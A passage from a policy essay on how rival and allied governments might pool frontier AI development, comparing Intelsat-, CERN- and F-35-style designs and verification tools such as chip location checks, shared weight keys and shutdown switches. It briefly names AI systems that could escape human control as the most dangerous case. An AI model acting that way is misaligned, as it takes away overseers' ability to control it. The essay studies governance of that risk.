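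AI may keep r high, because a country that expects its rival to pull ahead has more reason to distrust that rival. Rendall and colleagues also mention the more hopeful possibility that very capable AI could help countries make binding commitments. That would remove a key step in Powell's argument, which is that nobody can hold a state to a promise not to use its new strength. But a government would have to trust the AI that enforced the promise, which its rival might have built.

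The United States also couldn't take back a model's weights if it gave them to China during a thaw and relations broke down a year later.

### Whether fading could come in time

The most dangerous systems would be those that could disarm a nuclear rival or escape human control. If rivals will cooperate only after frontier AI becomes less militarily decisive, it matters a great deal whether that happens before someone builds such a system.

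The historical record is discouraging because replacement, saturation and separation usually begin after the dangerous version of a technology exists, as they did with airships, nuclear weapons and submarine reactors. Only disappointment, as with magnetic fusion, can make a technology harmless before anyone has built the weapon.

For a general-purpose technology, D also depends on its most dangerous current use. Code-breaking might fade by 2030 as the internet changes its algorithms, but by then AI may be good at something else. Suppose that a new military use appears every *a* months on average, and that rivals need *c* months to neutralize it. The average number of uses that still matter at any time is

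c ÷ a

Defenses against each dangerous use of frontier AI aren't enough to end its military decisiveness. New uses also have to appear more slowly than old ones are neutralized. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new use appears every six months on average and takes two years to neutralize. Four uses would then be without a defense on average, and if they appear at random, the chance that there are none at a given time is e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent. If a new use appeared only every four years, that chance would be e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent.

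Frontier AI's military decisiveness would therefore fade first only if several things were true. Progress would have to slow well before AI systems could improve themselves without human help, either because chips and money ran short or because present methods hit a limit. Defenses would have to spread quickly, including to hospitals and water companies that now take years to replace old software. The second-place country would have to stay close enough that its rival's lead never seemed worth a war. And submarines and mobile missiles would have to remain hard to find, so that each side could still retaliate whatever happened in cyberspace.

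None of these is impossible, and the first would make the others much easier. But scores on general tests were still rising in November 2026, so a government couldn't plan on a natural slowdown. Governments could also slow progress deliberately, as the NSA reportedly has with code-breaking. A country that did this alone would mainly give up its lead, since, as Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". To slow both countries, they would have to reach an agreement while AI still mattered for war.

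## Pooling AI work while it still matters militarily

Governments that want to pool AI work before its military decisiveness (D) fades would have to change another term in the earlier inequality. A state pools when the money it saves plus the security benefit of including its partner (S + N) exceeds the loss it expects from what the partner learns (r × t × D). While D is high, a joint project needs partners who trust each other, a way to keep them from learning much, or a very large benefit.

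The four designs below attempt this in different ways. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all economically useful human work at lower cost.

| Design | Members | Control | Place for China | Terms it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies, then anyone who buys in | The US holds 52% of votes, but allies can block major decisions | Can join, but not as a founder | r and S |
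| CERN for AI | The US and allies, eventually every country | Unsettled, but widely shared | A possible partner once security is good enough | t, then r |
| Allied public–private partnership | The US, its allies and leading companies | The US government, after consulting the others | None | r and S |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | A company board, under the host government's rules | Can buy shares | t, and how unequal the gains are |

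### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat was an international organization that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, and the telephone company AT&T wanted to, but an AT&T network would mainly have served rich countries. President Kennedy's government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in poorer countries. It chose an international system without any real pressure from its allies, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the AI research group Forethought.

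A US law passed in August 1962 created COMSAT, a private company with 15 directors, three of whom the president appointed. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that made them joint owners of the Intelsat satellite system, with COMSAT as its manager. The members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions.

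Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent. But important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members deadlocked for 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could not block a decision forever. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

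Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. US allies had accepted American dominance of Intelsat in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent.

Satellite communication had military value, partly because it might keep working after a nuclear attack. But armed forces built their own classified systems, and American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from those systems. The members therefore pooled only the civil branch of the technology. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. So Intelsat is good evidence that allies will share a strategically important technology, but it provides little evidence about rivals.

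### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls a work in progress, adapts this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory. Other countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access, some equity and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI.

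The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, barely enough to pass a major decision, and any four of them could block one. The United States could decide everything else alone, so the project would pool control only over major decisions.

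The allies' main worry would be that the United States might seize the project once it succeeded. Forethought proposes putting half of the data centers in other countries, giving every founder's leaders a switch to shut the machines down, and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. Cryptographers already know how to split a key in this way. They hide it in a curve that any six points determine, and each founder would get one point. Five founders who combined their points would still learn nothing about the key.

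The most serious objection is that AGI would matter far more in war than satellites did, so the United States would be less willing to share it, and American law might forbid sharing it. Forethought replies that the project could admit only close allies at first and give later members less access. These limits would keep rivalry (r) low but would not make China a safer partner. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. But China would have to stop training its own frontier models and rely on promises from a project that the United States mostly controlled, and it would not get a shutdown switch. The Soviet Union refused a similar bargain when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

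### CERN for AI

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, proposes a civilian AI project named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The partners would first build highly secure chips and data centers. They would then do safety research together and agree on how to proceed before jointly pushing AI well past human ability. Finally, they would distribute the results, or weaker versions of them, around the world.

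This order matters because it reduces leakage (t) before there is much to leak. Brundage would also test whether the project could keep some research secrets in separate compartments, so that one leaker or departing member couldn't take everything. Partners could build trust by committing in small steps. One company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, another might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3 percent.

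Pooling AI work in small steps fits Powell's finding that a small shift in power doesn't necessarily make a threat credible. But many small shifts can add up to a large one, and a government might reasonably expect its partner to leave just before the last and most valuable step.

Brundage thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long, because China is strong in AI and so much of the chip supply depends on Taiwan. He sees a serious possibility that both the United States and China would take part if the partners did the security work openly. He admits he has no settled answer on military uses, which the real CERN never had to deal with.

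He also takes seriously the objection that this repeats the Baruch Plan. He replies that AI began in companies rather than weapons programs, so the people involved have different incentives, and that its supply chain is easier to control. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The first argument is weaker now that the NSA is trying to restrict some of the companies' research. The second has held up better, though controlling the supply chain gives China a strong reason to build its own.

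Both this design and Forethought's depend on secure hardware that may not exist yet. A model has to be decrypted to run, and Brundage wrote that the best-protected parts of AI chips were too small to hold a full-size model. Until that changes, whoever operates the building can probably copy the weights.

### A partnership modeled on a fighter jet

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that CERN, the space station and ITER are poor models for frontier AI because they have no significant dual use. That is less true of the station, which American officials cared about partly because its builders also made missile parts. But Belfield is right that none of the three required rivals to share something as useful in war as a frontier model. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

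His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and received different levels of access in return. Under his plan, the US government would decide after consulting allied governments and companies, which could leave if they were unhappy. By the strict definition this isn't pooling, because one state would control the project.

One objection is that adding partners increases the risk of espionage, as Klaus Fuchs showed at Los Alamos. Belfield replies that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with these allies, and that American security agencies could guard the data centers on American soil. He ranks an allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria, placing it first on five, second on security and last on feasibility.

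Belfield expects large savings (S) because he thinks the largest training runs and their data centers will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The savings may be smaller for two reasons. Private investors pay for most frontier AI now, so a public project would be a new expense for the US government, as ITER was in 1998. And Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders although China has received about a seventh as much computing power, so the biggest data center may not be essential. Allies probably have more to offer in chip-making equipment and skilled people than in money.

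### Selling shares to rivals

The open global investment model would leave the development of AGI to one or more companies, probably American, and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares. A single foreign country might own up to, say, 20 percent. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them or force foreigners to sell. This is the easiest of the four designs to adopt because it is close to how AI development already works.

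Leakage could be very low, because a shareholder gets dividends and votes but no weights or research secrets. Shares would also narrow the gap in gains that worried Grieco. In his formula, U = V − k(W − V), a state's satisfaction U depends on its own gain V, its partner's gain W, and its sensitivity k to the gap between them. If an American company gains 100 and China's k is 0.5, China's U is −50 when it owns none of the company. If China owns a fifth and Americans own the rest, its U rises to 20 − 0.5 × (80 − 20) = −10. With that stake, U would be positive only if k were below one third.

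Money isn't the main thing a rival fears losing. Washington could still keep the strongest models for its own armed forces, so China would have good reason to continue its own program no matter how many shares it held. The usual reply is that China would have even more reason to race against a secret American project or a closed company. This seems right, but shares would then ease the rivalry only a little, and each country would still develop its own AI.

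### Why allies are the easier case

Among close allies, r is so low that they can share a very decisive technology even if a lot leaks. Suppose that S + N is 10 and D is 1,000. If r is 0.01, the expected loss can't exceed 10 even if the partner learns everything. If r is 0.5, as it might be between the United States and China, t has to stay below

10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02

or 2 percent. Engineers from both countries could hardly train a frontier model together and keep leakage that low.

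Belfield argues that an allied project could reassure China, because an American president couldn't easily persuade several allies to join a surprise attack, and because the project would produce records it could share. But he also expects the project to keep China away from the best chips, and acknowledges that China might feel threatened. I expect the exclusion would matter more to Beijing than the reassurance, at least until the project let Chinese inspectors in.

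### The Joint Verification Experiment

Rivals have sometimes worked together on a decisive technology by limiting the work to measurement. In 1988 American and Soviet nuclear weapons scientists worked together for the first time, at each other's test sites. They wanted to settle an argument about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the treaty, but the US Senate had not approved it, and American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

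The argument was about how to measure an explosion from abroad. Seismologists estimate its power from the size of the waves it sends through the ground, and American formulas relied heavily on tests in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens these waves, while the rock under the Soviet sites carried them better, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. American officials corrected for the difference, but by too little.

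The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the power of the explosion. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, for another on 14 September. The treaty took effect in December 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement, according to *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* by Ifft, who had helped negotiate the original treaty.

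Nuclear weapons were still as decisive as any technology. The rivalry was easing but far from over, and both delegations included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). The cable measured what a bomb did to the surrounding rock and revealed little about how to build one. As with Apollo–Soyuz, the two sides could work together because the joint work taught them little about each other's weapons.

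Even measuring equipment can seem too sensitive to share. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. By the time the Soviet Union accepted, its forces had entered Afghanistan, and new American technology controls prevented the United States from supplying the equipment.

Van der Vink and Paine, who favored a complete test ban, thought the experiment was partly a way to avoid one. A cable beside the bomb is useless against a test that nobody has announced, so it could never have verified a complete ban. Seismology could also have done the job nearly as well. If each of *n* independent methods is accurate to within a factor of 2, combining them is accurate to within a factor of

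2^(1/√n)

Three methods together would therefore be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, compared with the 1.3 that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured 140.

The participants valued meeting each other more than the cable measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Los Alamos and Sarov began joint experiments five years later, though the collapse of the Soviet Union in the meantime may also have helped make them possible.

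### Joint tools for slowing AI down

The AI equivalent would be joint work on ways to check an agreement, with each country keeping its models to itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, asked for something similar. It called on Washington to back international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

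They reason that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control, yet no company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter doesn't mention China or propose a joint laboratory. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the leaders of other large companies supported him, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

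Belfield describes some tools that rivals might develop together. One checks where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. The inspector learns nothing about what the chip is computing. Another tool would keep a group of chips from starting a large training run until every party to an agreement had approved it.

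Such tools would save little money, but they could bring a large security benefit (N) with very low leakage. Their main weakness, which the CORRTEX cable shared, is that they work only on machines that a country has declared or that contain the right hardware. Finding a secret data center would take other methods, such as tracking chip sales and electricity use. Inspectors would also have to work fast, because a few months of cheating could produce a large lead if AI were improving quickly.

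The risk of joint safety research depends on what is shared. Rivals could probably share methods for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. Testing each other's models for hacking ability, which Brundage recommends for companies, would be riskier between governments, because a good test might teach the testers new attacks.

### Whether governments should take control first

Some people who want an international AI project expect governments to take over AI development first. The space station and ITER both grew out of state programs, and each side of the argument can cite them.

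The argument that state control would make later pooling easier has four steps:

1. A joint project needs someone on each side who can commit equipment, staff and money. NASA and the Russian Space Agency could do this for the station, and ITER's members do it through their Domestic Agencies.
2. A government can't reliably promise to share or stop work that it doesn't control. Yeltsin could give up the Indian engine contract because Glavkosmos belonged to the state, and even then the company objected.
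3. Private companies own most frontier AI.
4. Governments would therefore find it easier to make and keep an agreement if they took control of AI development.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) shows how a government could prepare for such an agreement. Her design for a US government project includes a team that develops ways to verify international limits, a division that plans for diplomacy with rivals, and a board with the legal power to stop training. She takes no position on whether the government should set up the project.

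The opposing argument is that state control would make pooling harder:

1. Governments tend to keep militarily useful technology secret. American law covered fusion reactors before anyone knew how to build one.
2. Secrecy makes rivals more suspicious. Belfield says it contributed to Cold War scares such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed they had fallen behind.
3. State control gives defense ministries more influence. The Pentagon opposed the joint fusion reactor in 1985, and in 1987 it was ready to build a space station without allies if they insisted on restricting military use.
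4. National programs create laboratories, contractors and politicians with something to lose from sharing. Many American physicists wanted a collider of their own, and Russia's parliament fought the concession on rocket engines.
5. Governments that took control of AI development would therefore find it harder to share later.

The first argument is correct that somebody must have the authority to sign, but governments can get that authority without owning the technology. COMSAT, a private company, managed Intelsat under an agreement between governments. The US government already decides who may buy advanced chips, and it could pass a law requiring AI companies to admit inspectors or halt a training run.

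The second argument overstates some of the obstacles. Reagan overruled the Pentagon on fusion, so it had influence but not a veto. People whose jobs depend on a national program may also want to share it when money runs out, as the heads of the Russian Space Agency and Energia did when they proposed the station merger. But secrecy did limit contact in fusion research well into the 1980s. History News Network's *Classified Soviet documents published in English at National Security Archive website* describes how Velikhov, the physicist who proposed the joint reactor, had to challenge the Soviet military to let American scientists in.

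The US Energy Department paid for both magnetic and inertial fusion research but shared only the magnetic work with Moscow. Inertial fusion was more useful for weapons, which may explain why most of it came under the weapons budget and much of it was secret. Because the government controlled both, whether a program can be shared probably depends more on its purpose than on who owns it.

A government takeover of frontier AI would probably resemble a weapons program more than a civil one. The congressional commission that proposed a national AGI program in 2024 modeled it on the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States stopped sharing that project's results even with Britain. A takeover in the next few years would therefore more likely delay pooling AI work with China than prepare for it. Laws that let governments inspect data centers and stop training runs would provide most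 of the authority needed for an agreement, with less risk of making the whole field a military secret.
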